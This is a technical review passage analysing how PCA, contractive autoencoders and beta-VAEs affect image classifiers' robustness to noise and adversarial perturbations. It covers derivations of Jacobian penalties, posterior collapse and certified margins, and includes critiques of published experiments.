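The proof requires Euclidean distance, a distribution whose intrinsic dimension varies smoothly, and a number of examples that tends to infinity. Experiments with up to a billion points showed the same trend, with a gentler slope on the smaller image datasets. For neural networks, Amsaleg and colleagues offer only a conjecture. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis both to perturbations that move an image away from a target and to the target's own list of neighbours. The extended analysis still concerns rankings by distance.

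Haldar and colleagues find the opposite trend. With the number of inputs fixed at 2,000, their simulated networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension increased. The two studies measure different things. Amsaleg and colleagues express the perturbation as a fraction of the distance to another example, whereas in Haldar and colleagues' model the clusters move further apart as the intrinsic dimension grows, so an attack needs a larger perturbation. Haldar and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the gap between the number of inputs and the intrinsic dimension. When they added grey borders to MNIST digits, which changes no distance between images, networks became easier to attack. PCA would completely undo this effect, because a constant border has no variance and gets no weight in any component. Photographs of dogs and churches also became easier to attack as their size increased from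 64 to 320 pixels a side, although their estimated intrinsic dimension stayed between about 12 and 31, depending on the estimator. The extra pixels in these photographs do vary, so a projection removes the added vulnerability only to the extent that the classifier's sensitivity lies in the directions the projection deletes.

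## What contractive penalties and KL weighting do to an encoder, derived

An encoder's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each code coordinate with respect to each pixel. For PCA it is the fixed matrix $W$, so a given change in the pixels has the same effect on the code at every image. A nonlinear encoder's Jacobian varies from image to image, and ordinary autoencoder training does nothing to keep it small. The contractive penalty acts on the Jacobian directly, while the KL term of a variational autoencoder affects it only indirectly.

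### The contractive penalty

Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, train an encoder $A$ and a decoder $B$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big(\|x-B(A(x))\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|J_A(x)\|_F^2\Big), \qquad \|J_A(x)\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2,$$

where the outer sum runs over the training images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

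If every pixel receives small independent noise of standard deviation $s$, the expected squared distance that the code moves is about $s^2$ times this squared Frobenius norm, or $s^2\|J_A(x)\|_F^2$. For PCA with 40 components the squared norm is 40, which again gives a noise length of $\sqrt{40}\,s$. A small worst-case perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the code by about $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value of the Jacobian. That value never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so the penalty limits it too. The limit is loose because the sum over all directions can be fairly small while one direction stays very sensitive.

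In the original version each code coordinate is a sigmoid unit, $z_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w_i^\top x+b_i)})$. Its slope is $z_i(1-z_i)$, so

$$\|J_A(x)\|_F^2=\sum_i z_i^2(1-z_i)^2\,\|w_i\|_2^2.$$

For tanh units, *Contractive De-noising Auto-encoder* (2013) replaces the slope with $(1+z_i)(1-z_i)$. With sigmoid units, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by pushing units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A unit at 0.05 adds about 1/28 as much to the penalty as a unit at 0.5 with the same weights. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out that the penalty indirectly encourages saturation, and Rifai and colleagues found that 86% of units were saturated in a contractive autoencoder on MNIST, compared with 50% in a plain autoencoder.

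### Which directions stay sensitive

The balance between the penalty and the reconstruction error is easiest to see in a linear autoencoder with tied weights, meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Take one principal direction, along which the training images have variance $L$. The encoder multiplies the image's component in that direction by a gain $\gamma$, and the decoder multiplies the result by $\gamma$ again. The expected objective for this direction is $(1-\gamma^2)^2L+\lambda\gamma^2$, which is smallest at

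$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda}{2L}}\quad\text{if } L>\frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \gamma=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the encoder has a gain of 0.97 along a direction of variance 1 and 0.71 along a direction of variance 0.1, and it drops a direction of variance 0.02 from the code. The gain never exceeds 1, so this encoder never amplifies a disturbance.

Rifai and colleagues describe a similar balance around each image in a nonlinear encoder. Reconstruction requires the encoder to distinguish neighbouring training images, so the encoder must stay sensitive to the changes between them, such as a small shift or rotation of a digit. Reconstruction doesn't require sensitivity in directions where the data do not vary, so the penalty reduces the encoder's sensitivity there. Unlike PCA, a contractive encoder can stay sensitive to different directions around different images, which makes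 sense because tilting a 7 and widening a 0 change different pixels.

The number of large singular values in the encoder's Jacobian indicates how many input directions the encoder preserves. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, Rifai and colleagues found fewer large singular values for the contractive encoder than for a plain one. Their MNIST encoders had 1,000 units for 784 pixels, so any reduction in dimension came from the contraction, not from a shorter code. An informed attacker can still perturb inputs along the preserved directions, as with PCA.

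### Weight decay and training on noisy images

The Jacobian of a linear encoder is its weight matrix, so its contractive penalty is the same as weight decay. In a sigmoid encoder the two differ, because saturation can lower the Jacobian while the weights stay large. Weight decay still has a contractive effect, since *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) shows that decay on the encoder's and decoder's weights lowers an upper bound on the Jacobian of the full map from image to reconstruction. Attributing a gain in robustness to the contractive penalty therefore requires a comparison with an autoencoder trained with weight decay.

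A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy image and learns to rebuild the clean one. Write $R(x)=B(A(x))$ for the rebuilt image. For Gaussian noise $\eta$ with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R(x+\eta)-x\|_2^2\approx\|R(x)-x\|_2^2+\sigma^2\|J_R(x)\|_F^2+\sigma^2\,(R(x)-x)^\top\Delta R(x),$$

where $\Delta R$ adds up the second derivatives of each output pixel. Rifai and colleagues set the last term aside because it shrinks along with the reconstruction error. *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026) shows that the term survives when a limit on the number of bits prevents exact reconstruction. A code of 40 numbers usually prevents it too, so noise training of a nonlinear front end is not quite equivalent to a Jacobian penalty.

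For a classifier that takes the code as input, the more important difference is that denoising penalises the Jacobian of the rebuilt image rather than that of the code. The rebuilt image may be stable only because the decoder is insensitive to certain changes in the code, and those changes would still reach the classifier. Rifai and colleagues prefer the contractive penalty for this reason. Denoising has the advantage of using noise of a finite size, whereas the contractive penalty, as Bengio and colleagues point out, encourages robustness only to infinitesimal changes in the input.

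### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

The objective contains the Jacobian only at the training images. If its largest singular value stayed below some number $K$ all along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the code could move by at most $K\|\delta\|_2$. But the penalty applies to that line only at $x$, and only if $x$ is a training image.

Even at a training image, the derivative can poorly predict how an encoder's output will respond to a perturbation of realistic size. Take a sigmoid unit with an output of 0.05 and a weight vector of length 10. Its derivative predicts that a perturbation of L2 length 0.29 along the weights will raise the output by 0.14. The output actually rises by 0.45, because the perturbation moves the unit into the steep middle of the sigmoid. Rifai and colleagues saw a similar effect in whole codes. They measured the ratio of the distance between two codes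 to the distance between their images. For contractive encoders, this ratio at first rose as the images moved apart, and it peaked at about the largest distance between two training images.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the code. If the encoder halves every code and the classifier doubles its weights, the penalty falls to a quarter and no decision changes. In the linear example, a decoder with its own weights could use a gain of $1/\gamma$ and rebuild the direction perfectly, however small $\gamma$ is. The objective would then approach zero as $\gamma$ shrinks, without the encoder removing any disturbance. Rifai and colleagues prevent this by tying the decoder's weights to the encoder's, and Bengio and colleagues add that tying should also make the decoder contractive.

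Tied weights do not restrict a classifier trained on the code afterwards. How much its scores change with the input depends on the product of its gradient and the encoder's Jacobian, so a small encoder Jacobian alone is not evidence that the classifier's decisions are stable.

### The beta-VAE objective

Let $c_j(x)$ be the mean, or centre, of code coordinate $j$ and $\sigma_j(x)$ its standard deviation, so that a sampled code is $z_j=c_j+\sigma_j\xi_j$ with $\xi_j$ standard normal. The beta-VAE minimises

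$$\frac{1}{2v}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-B(z)\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\big(c_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The constant $v$ is the assumed variance of the noise around each rebuilt pixel. The second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with centre 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL sum but carries no information about the image. A coordinate with centre 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8 before multiplication by $\beta$.

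*From Points to Spheres* (Shi, 2025) describes each code as a ball instead of a point. The KL term pulls the centres towards zero and stops the balls from shrinking to points. When Shi kept only the pull on the centres, the codes collapsed into a dense, fragmented cluster. The full KL term therefore prevents the encoder from simply scaling down all its codes, which the contractive penalty allows. Moving the centres closer together would make the balls overlap and raise the reconstruction error.

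Dividing the objective by $\beta$ shows that, for fixed $v$, the best encoder and decoder depend only on the product $\beta v$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without $v$. Many programs add $\beta$ times the KL term to a plain sum of squared errors, which amounts to setting $v=0.5$, as *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) notes. Averaging the squared error over 784 pixels instead amounts to setting $v=392$, which increases $\beta v$ by a factor of 784 for the same $\beta$.

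### The linear case

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) prove in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the best linear VAE recovers the principal components themselves. The KL term thus removes a plain linear autoencoder's freedom to rotate and stretch the code, except that components of equal variance can still mix, as *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) illustrates. Experiments in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) indicate that changing $\beta$ does not rotate the components.

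One can therefore study each direction separately. Let $L$ again be the variance of the data along it, $\gamma$ the encoder's gain, $w$ the decoder's weight and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the code. The objective for this direction is

$$\frac{1}{2v}\big[(1-w\gamma)^2L+w^2\sigma^2\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\gamma^2L+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ to zero gives $\gamma=w/(w^2+\beta v)$ and $\sigma^2=\beta v/(w^2+\beta v)$. The derivative with respect to $w$ then gives $w^2=L-\beta v$, so that

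$$\gamma=\frac{\sqrt{L-\beta v}}{L},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\beta v}{L}\qquad\text{if } L>\beta v.$$

If $L\le\beta v$, the best solution has $\gamma=0$ and $\sigma=1$, so the encoder ignores that direction. *Multi-Rate VAE* (2022) gives the matrix form of this solution for $v=1$. The table compares the gains for $v=0.01$ with the gains of whitened PCA and of the contractive encoder with tied weights.

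| Variance $L$ | Whitened PCA | Contractive, $\lambda=0.1$ | VAE, $\beta=1$ | VAE, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 7.1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The KL weight acts like a soft version of PCA's choice of components. It removes directions with variance $L$ below $\beta v$ and weakens those just above it. The VAE also rescales the directions it keeps, with gain $\sqrt{1-\beta v/L} \cdot 1/\sqrt{L}$. The first factor is the gain of the contractive encoder with $\lambda=2\beta v$, and the second is whitening. A linear VAE is therefore a contractive encoder followed by whitening, which magnifies the weaker directions among those kept.

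The cut-off limits this magnification. The gain is largest at $L=2\beta v$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt{\beta v})$, or 5.0 at $\beta=1$ and 2.2 at $\beta=5$. Ordinary whitening has no such limit. Still, the VAE partly shares whitening's weakness, because its gain is highest in directions just above the cut-off.

In the earlier example with two directions and two classes, the principal components have variances of about 5.0 and 0.018. With $v=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, the encoder magnifies the weak component 11 times as much as the strong one. The weak component drops out when $\beta$ reaches 1.8, and the strong one when $\beta$ reaches about 500. Between these values, a linear classifier applied to the centre of the code makes the same decisions as one applied after one-component PCA. The encoder's gain falls from 0.45 to zero over this range, but shrinking a single coordinate does not change its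 sign, so the smaller Jacobian adds no robustness.

If the classifier instead reads sampled codes, sampling adds noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{\beta v/L}$ to each kept coordinate. Dividing by the gain gives the equivalent pixel noise, $\sqrt{\beta vL/(L-\beta v)}$, which always exceeds $\sqrt{\beta v}$. Training on sampled codes therefore resembles training on images with pixel noise of at least 0.1 at $\beta=1$, or 0.22 at $\beta=5$, along the kept directions, so an improvement in robustness from a VAE front end may come from this noise rather than from compression.

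### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder gives a coordinate the same standard normal distribution for every image. The classifier then receives only noise from that coordinate if it uses samples, or a constant if it uses the mean. If the lost direction separated two classes, accuracy on clean images falls, as it does when PCA removes such a direction.

A badly scaled objective can cause complete collapse. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the variance along any direction of a 784-pixel image is at most 784 × 0.25 = 196. A linear VAE trained on the squared error averaged over pixels has $v=392$, which is above this limit, so at $\beta=1$ it drops every direction.

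In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold for complete collapse in nonlinear networks: $\beta v$ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. They tested it on shrunken, normalised Fashion-MNIST images, using a convolutional VAE with eight code coordinates and $v=1$. The KL term reached zero near the predicted $\beta$ of 22. A test on small greyscale CIFAR-10 images also matched the prediction. The coordinates seemed to collapse one after another, as they do in the linear case. The derivation covers only small departures from the collapsed state, so it does not rule out a better solution further away.

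Lucas and colleagues measured partial collapse, counting a coordinate as collapsed if its KL term stayed below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. In a nonlinear VAE with 200 coordinates trained on MNIST, the share of collapsed coordinates was zero at $v=0.01$, 3% at 0.1, 27% at 1 and 90% at 10. Because only $\beta v$ matters, raising $\beta$ tenfold at fixed $v$ should have the same effect as one of these tenfold steps in $v$. The pattern was less regular on CelebA, where 33% of 500 coordinates collapsed at $v=0.1$, 3% at 1 and 81% at 10. Lucas and colleagues also show that maximising the exact likelihood of a linear model with too large a $v$ loses the same components, so the KL term is not the only cause of collapse.

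The KL weight can become much more destructive if training also adjusts $v$. In the linear example, the mean squared error along a kept direction is exactly $\beta v$. A model that re-estimates the noise in that direction from this error multiplies $v$ by $\beta$ each time, so for $\beta>1$ the estimate grows until the direction drops out. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, prove that a linear VAE whose decoder learns a full noise covariance collapses completely for any $\beta$ above 1. Their simulations with 100 inputs and 10 code coordinates gave the same result. Adding a separately weighted penalty on the squared reconstruction error kept the code informative over a much wider range of $\beta$.

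A single noise variance shared by all pixels is less prone to this runaway growth, because its estimate averages over many directions that the code never covered. The variance still rises with $\beta$, according to *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders*. Results for one value of $\beta$ are therefore hard to interpret unless a paper states whether $v$ was fixed.

*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) found that a linear VAE aligns its code with the directions of largest variance over the whole dataset, while a nonlinear one responds more to the variance around each point. A nonlinear VAE may therefore drop information in a different order from PCA.

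### Does a larger KL weight shrink the encoder's Jacobian?

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, average out the sampling noise to see what the objective penalises. For $v=1$ and small $\beta$, they arrive at an approximate objective without any randomness:

$$\frac12\|x-B(c(x))\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|c(x)\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\det\Big(I+\frac1\beta J_B^\top J_B\Big).$$

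The approximate objective penalises the length of the code and the Jacobian $J_B$ of the decoder, but does not include the encoder's Jacobian. The two penalties have opposite effects on the encoder's sensitivity. Shorter codes require a less sensitive encoder, while a decoder whose output changes slowly requires codes that lie further apart, and so a more sensitive encoder. On MNIST, the approximate objective stayed close to the true one over a fairly wide range of $\beta$.

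Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, cite this result with $J_A(x)\,x$ in place of the code $c(x)$, where $J_A$ is the Jacobian of the centre. They conclude that a larger $\beta$ penalises the encoder's Jacobian more. The substitution is exact for a piecewise-linear encoder without bias terms, but even then the penalty covers only the encoder's response along the image $x$. The conclusion still holds in the linear case, because every gain falls as $\beta$ rises. For the three directions in the table, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian falls from 5.9 at $\beta=1$ to 2.4 at $\beta=5$.

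### A robustness margin for VAEs

Camuto and colleagues call a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction of the perturbed image is more likely than not to lie within distance $r$ of a reference. The reference is the image that the decoder builds from the centre of the clean image's code. Let $p$ be the probability that a reconstruction of the clean image lies within that distance. They prove that the VAE is $r$-robust to every perturbation of L2 length up to at least

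$$\frac{\min_j\sigma_j(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_A(x)\|_F},$$

apart from higher-order terms, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof treats the code as a normal cloud. A perturbation shifts the cloud, and in the worst case the boundary between good and bad reconstructions lies across its narrowest axis.

The theorem assumes independent normal noise in each coordinate and $p$ above one half. It also assumes that the perturbation moves the centre of the cloud but does not change its spread. Camuto and colleagues support this simplification with attacks on 25 images per VAE, in which most of the damage came from the shift in the centre. The formula also replaces the encoder with its linear approximation at $x$. The approximation is exact for piecewise-linear networks only if the perturbation stays within one linear piece.

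In the linear example with $p=0.98$, the bound is 0.035 at $\beta=1$ and 0.19 at $\beta=5$. It is conservative because it pairs the narrowest axis with the combined gains of all directions. Treating each direction separately gives a margin of at least $\sqrt{\beta v}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is 0.21 at $\beta=1$ and 0.46 at $\beta=5$. These figures assume that $p$ stays the same, but for a fixed $r$, $p$ falls as $\beta$ rises because noisier codes scatter the reconstructions. Once $p$ drops below one half, the VAE is not $r$-robust even without a perturbation. Camuto and colleagues confirmed on trained networks that the smallest usable $r$ grows with $\beta$.

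The guarantee is about reconstructions, not class labels, but its proof uses the decoder only to divide codes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The same argument therefore applies to a classifier that takes a majority vote over sampled codes, with $p$ as the chosen class's share of the votes. It does not apply to a classifier that uses only the centre, because no sampling noise is involved.

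The experiments support the role of the encoder's variance more firmly than that of its Jacobian. Adding a constant of up to 1 to the encoder's standard deviations during training on MNIST increased the measured margin. Camuto and colleagues did not vary the Jacobian directly, because penalising it made the VAE a worse generator. They report in the main text that on MNIST the encoder's variance rises and its Jacobian norm falls as $\beta$ increases, but in the appendix captions for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they describe both as increasing.

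For MNIST, the linear theory supports the version in the main text, but for the other two datasets the paper does not clearly support a falling norm. The calculated bound still rose with $\beta$ on all three datasets. If the norm did rise, the encoder's variance must have grown enough to outweigh it, and a classifier that uses only the centre would not benefit from the larger variance.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) bounds a VAE's worst performance over a whole region of inputs, rather than relying on a linear approximation at a single point, and uses that bound as a training objective.

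## Experiments with random noise and common corruptions

In the two-direction example, a projection lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy under random noise by almost nine. Experiments can test whether dimensionality reduction has a similar effect on real images. Their results also depend on how the code's coordinates are scaled, whether the classifier was trained with noise, and which baseline the researchers chose.

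### PCA and random projections on small digits

The simplest test comes from Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*. The images are 8 by 8 grey digits from the software library scikit-learn. PCA or a random linear projection turns each image's 64 pixels into a code of 4 to 64 numbers, and logistic regression, a linear classifier, predicts the digit from the code. Katende trained on 1,294 clean images and added Gaussian noise only to the test images. Katende does not give the noise's standard deviation and says only that the noise should lower the accuracy of a classifier without dimensionality reduction by roughly 10 to 20 points. That classifier scored 96.9% on clean images and 76.4% on noisy ones.

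| Numbers in the code | PCA, clean | PCA, noisy | Random projection, clean | Random projection, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.5% | 79.3% | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 90.2% | 89.5% | 66.9% | 61.7% |
| 16 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 78.9% |
| 32 | 95.8% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| 64 | 95.7% | 10.1% | 96.8% | 94.4% |

With 32 components, PCA lowers clean accuracy by about one point and raises noisy accuracy by 18 points. The drop from clean to noisy accuracy is smallest with 8 components, at 0.7 points, but noisy accuracy is five points lower than with 32 because the classifier is already less accurate on clean images. With only 503 test images, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about one point, so the noisy results for 16 and 32 components are too close to rank.

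### Why 64 components failed

PCA with all 64 components rotates the data without discarding any of it, and logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on its weights learns an equivalent rule from rotated data. The last PCA row should therefore match the classifier without a front end. Instead, accuracy on noisy inputs fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

Katende does not explain the collapse, but the appendix describes standardising every code before classification. For PCA this amounts to whitening, which magnifies the weak components and any noise in them. Some border pixels in these digits are blank in all or nearly all images, so the last few components have almost no variance. Dividing by their tiny standard deviations can turn slight noise into enormous code values. Clean test images are blank in the same places, which would explain why clean accuracy hardly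 suffers. A code of 32 components leaves out the coordinates that whitening would magnify most.

The random projection to 64 numbers loses no information either, because almost every random 64 by 64 matrix is invertible. Its accuracy under noise is 94.4%, level with the best PCA result. Three classifiers therefore received the same information about each image, so compression cannot explain any of the difference between their accuracies under noise, which were 94.4%, 76.4% and 10.1%.

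Scaling might explain this result. Each randomly projected coordinate mixes all the pixels, so the coordinates have similar variances and standardising them changes little. Standardising raw pixels magnifies the rarely used ones at the border, and standardising principal components magnifies the weakest even more. This explanation is less certain than the one for the collapse, because the appendix also mentions standardising the pixels at the outset, and a random mixture of standardised pixels should be about as sensitive to noise as the pixels themselves. Whether or not scaling is the cause, the 18-point gain from PCA is measured against a weak baseline, and the experiment includes no classifier trained on noisy images.

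Katende proposes a different predictor of robustness, the estimated information about the label per code coordinate. Its correlation with accuracy under noise is only about 0.3 across the eleven classifiers, and close to zero if the collapsed PCA row is excluded.

### PCA, contractive and variational codes before one classifier

In *Mapper Based Classifier*, Cyranka, Georges and Meyer (2019) placed PCA, a contractive autoencoder, a deep autoencoder and a VAE before the same classifier, each with 20 latent coordinates. They trained on 10,000 or 60,000 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then disturbed the test images with Gaussian noise, blur, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. PCA did best on average. An autoencoder did better only for blur, and only with the smaller training set. A plausible reason is that blur tends to fall more in the directions that PCA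 keeps.

This is weaker evidence about the codes than it first appears, because the classifier also uses the original pixels. The method divides the range of each latent coordinate into ten overlapping intervals and groups the training images in each interval into clusters by pixel distance. A new image's code determines which clusters to search. The method then finds the six nearest training images in those clusters, again by pixel distance, and passes a weighted average of their cluster memberships to a neural network. Noise can therefore affect the decision without changing the code, and the pixel comparison may hide differences between the front ends.

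The measure of robustness also leaves out clean accuracy. Cyranka and colleagues count only test images that the classifier gets right without noise, and report the share it still gets right with noise. The measure doesn't penalize a front end that causes many errors on clean images, so a higher-ranked system kept more of its correct decisions under noise but was not necessarily right more often.

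### Noise in the training images

Kundu and colleagues trained both the autoencoder and the classifier under noise. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the encoder compresses 784 pixels into a code of 128 numbers, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the clean image from a noisy one. A separate network with three hidden layers then classifies the code. They shifted every pixel by a value drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution, and added occasional impulses of fixed size. The table gives the Cauchy scale $\gamma$ and the accuracy on noisy test images for three reconstruction losses.

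| Dataset and noise | $\gamma$ | Squared error | Fixed robust loss | Adaptive robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, high | 1.5 | 83.5% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| MNIST, low | 0.2 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, high | 1.5 | 71.7% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, low | 0.2 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, high | 0.2 | 54.1% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, low | 0.02 | 66.4% | 69.3% | 70.0% |
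| SVHN, high | 0.2 | 71.5% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| SVHN, low | 0.02 | 85.6% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

The impulses affect 20% of pixels at $\gamma = 1.5$, 2% at 0.2 and 0.2% at 0.02. The high setting for digits is extreme because half of all Cauchy draws exceed the scale in absolute value. Half the pixels therefore shift by more than 1.5, when the range from black to white is 1. Even at $\gamma = 0.2$, one pixel in eight shifts by more than the full range.

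A linear projection is poorly suited to this kind of noise. With Gaussian noise, a code coordinate that adds up many pixels gathers signal from all of them, while its noise stays at the level of a single pixel. But a weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is again Cauchy, with scale

$$\gamma\sum_i |w_i| = \gamma\,\|w\|_1.$$

Along a direction of unit length spread evenly over 784 pixels, the noise has scale $28\gamma$, so it grows as fast as the signal. PCA therefore loses the benefit calculated for Gaussian noise unless extreme pixel values are clipped first.

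These results don't show whether the 128-number code helps. Kundu and colleagues compare losses within one architecture, and they don't report accuracy on clean images or the accuracy of a classifier applied directly to the noisy pixels. For the colour datasets, the encoder increases the dimension, from 3,072 input values to 4 × 4 × 256 = 4,096 numbers.

The adaptive loss for a reconstruction error $e$ is $\ln(1+(|e|/\sigma)^\alpha)$, where training adjusts $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ along with the network. Over five runs, it beat squared error by a statistically significant margin in seven of the eight settings. Kundu and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller influence of extreme errors. However, the decoder's output and the clean target both lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1, even when the input noise is extreme. They also applied a weight penalty only to the networks with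 the adaptive loss, after it did not help the others in preliminary runs, so the loss may not be the only cause of the improvement.

The accuracies on CIFAR-10 are low even when the noise is weak. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) trained eleven ordinary image networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and reached accuracies between 84% and 95%. Part of the gap between those accuracies and 70% may come from training the encoder without labels, rather than from noise.

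Noise during training also makes the test easier in one respect, because the encoder and classifier can learn what the noise looks like. Katende's classifiers had no noise in their training data. Kundu and colleagues did not test what happens when the noise changes after training. Rifai and colleagues tested contractive autoencoders on an older benchmark of digits on random-noise backgrounds, which also has noise in both the training and test images. They fine-tuned the whole network with labels, so their test does not isolate the effect of a fixed contractive code.

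### How noise moves autoencoder codes

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2024), in *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants*, measured the latent codes without using a classifier. They trained a convolutional autoencoder and a VAE with a KL weight of 0.8 on clean MNIST images, and a denoising autoencoder on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. They then encoded 300 test images at each of eleven noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The preprint gives these levels as standard deviations. The published text calls them variances, which would make the largest standard deviation 0.32, but a figure caption in the published version still gives a standard deviation of 0.1.

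In a two-dimensional map of the codes, noise moved the convolutional autoencoder's codes furthest from the clean ones and the VAE's least, with the denoising autoencoder in between. The quality of the VAE's reconstructions also stayed constant as the noise increased. But a VAE that packs all its codes closely together would show the same small movement, and its codes for a 4 and a 9 may be as close as those for a clean image and its noisy version.

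The main evidence given for the VAE's stability is the rank (the number of independent directions) of covariance matrices computed from the codes. Each code has 7 × 7 × 128 = 6,272 numbers, eight times as many as the image has pixels. Arranging these numbers in a table of 128 rows and 49 columns gives a covariance matrix of rank at most 48. The VAE's matrices had rank 48 for every image at every noise level. For clean images, the ranks ranged from 29 to 48 in both the convolutional and denoising autoencoders. At the strongest noise, they ranged from 34 to 48 in the convolutional autoencoder and from 47 to 48 in the denoising one.

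A table of random numbers would also have rank 48, so the VAE's codes could reach this maximum even if they were random samples that carried no information about the image. The three models reconstructed MNIST about equally well, which suggests that the posterior did not collapse completely, but the constant rank is not evidence of a more stable classifier.

### PCA on the features of a trained network

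PCA can also compress the features that a trained network computes from an image. Yadav took the 512 numbers that ResNet18, a standard image network, passes to its final layer, projected them onto their leading principal components, and gave the result to the unchanged final layer. Without the projection, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.84%. Keeping 48, 16 or 9 components lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, but keeping 8 lowered it by 3.0 points and keeping 7 by 5.2.

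A natural explanation for the sudden loss below nine components is that the averages of ten classes span at most nine directions around their common mean, and training with labels had already made these directions carry most of the features' variance. Raw pixels have not been shaped by such training, so this result does not imply that nine principal components would suffice for raw photographs.

Yadav tested noise separately from PCA, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.6 to the features. ResNet18 lost 1.5 points and the similar but deeper ResNet34 lost 1.7, while DenseNet121, whose layers have many more direct connections between them, lost 75.7. PCA could have helped the two ResNets only slightly, because they lost so little. It might help DenseNet121 if the harmful noise lay outside the leading components, but Yadav did not test this.

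Unlike noise added to the features, noise in the image passes through the earlier layers, which transform it, and it may end up mostly in the components that PCA keeps. Neither Yadav nor Kundu and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, so their results do not extend to fog, contrast changes or file compression.

### Clean accuracy and code size

In Katende's experiment, going from 32 components to 8 should halve the length of the Gaussian noise left in the code. But noise lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points at 32 components, so removing more of it could help only a little, and the reduction to 8 components lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

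Autoencoders can preserve more classification accuracy than PCA when codes are short. The 2026 thesis *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* compared PCA with two convolutional autoencoders on MNIST, using codes of up to 24 numbers. A fixed, simulated quantum system transformed each code, and a single trained layer then classified the result. Both autoencoders beat PCA at every code size. The larger autoencoder reached about 98% test accuracy with codes of 18 to 20 numbers, and the gap to PCA narrowed as the codes grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the larger autoencoder kept its lead over PCA at every code size.

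PCA's disadvantage at small sizes comes partly from the particular projection it uses, not just from being linear. *Uncertainty Autoencoders* (2018) compared PCA with another linear encoder, trained together with a decoder to preserve information about the image. With eight kinds of classifier on MNIST, the learned projection beat PCA in most cases, and by the largest margins when the code was short.

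The type of autoencoder also matters. Zhan and colleagues froze five encoders trained on MNIST and trained the same small network on each encoder's codes. Their own method, which orders the coordinates by variance, had an error of 1.44%, compared with 2.08% for a VAE variant and 3.76% for an earlier autoencoder designed to imitate PCA. None of these three comparisons used test images with added noise, so they do not show whether the autoencoders keep their advantage on noisy images.

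### What random noise leaves untested

A system can be almost perfectly reliable under random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation about a tenth as long. Suppose Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ flips a linear classifier's decision on an image only once in a thousand draws. The margin is then about $3.1s\|w\|_2$, where $w$ is the weight vector on the pixels, so an attacker needs a perturbation of length about $3.1s$, with or without a PCA front end. That is 39% of the noise's length for a 64-pixel image and 11% for a 784-pixel image.

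With two classes and a linear classifier, a front end that makes an image more robust to Gaussian noise also makes it more robust to L2 attacks, because both kinds of robustness depend on the margin divided by $\|w\|_2$. This need not hold for nonlinear encoders and classifiers, because a misclassified input may lie close to the image in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

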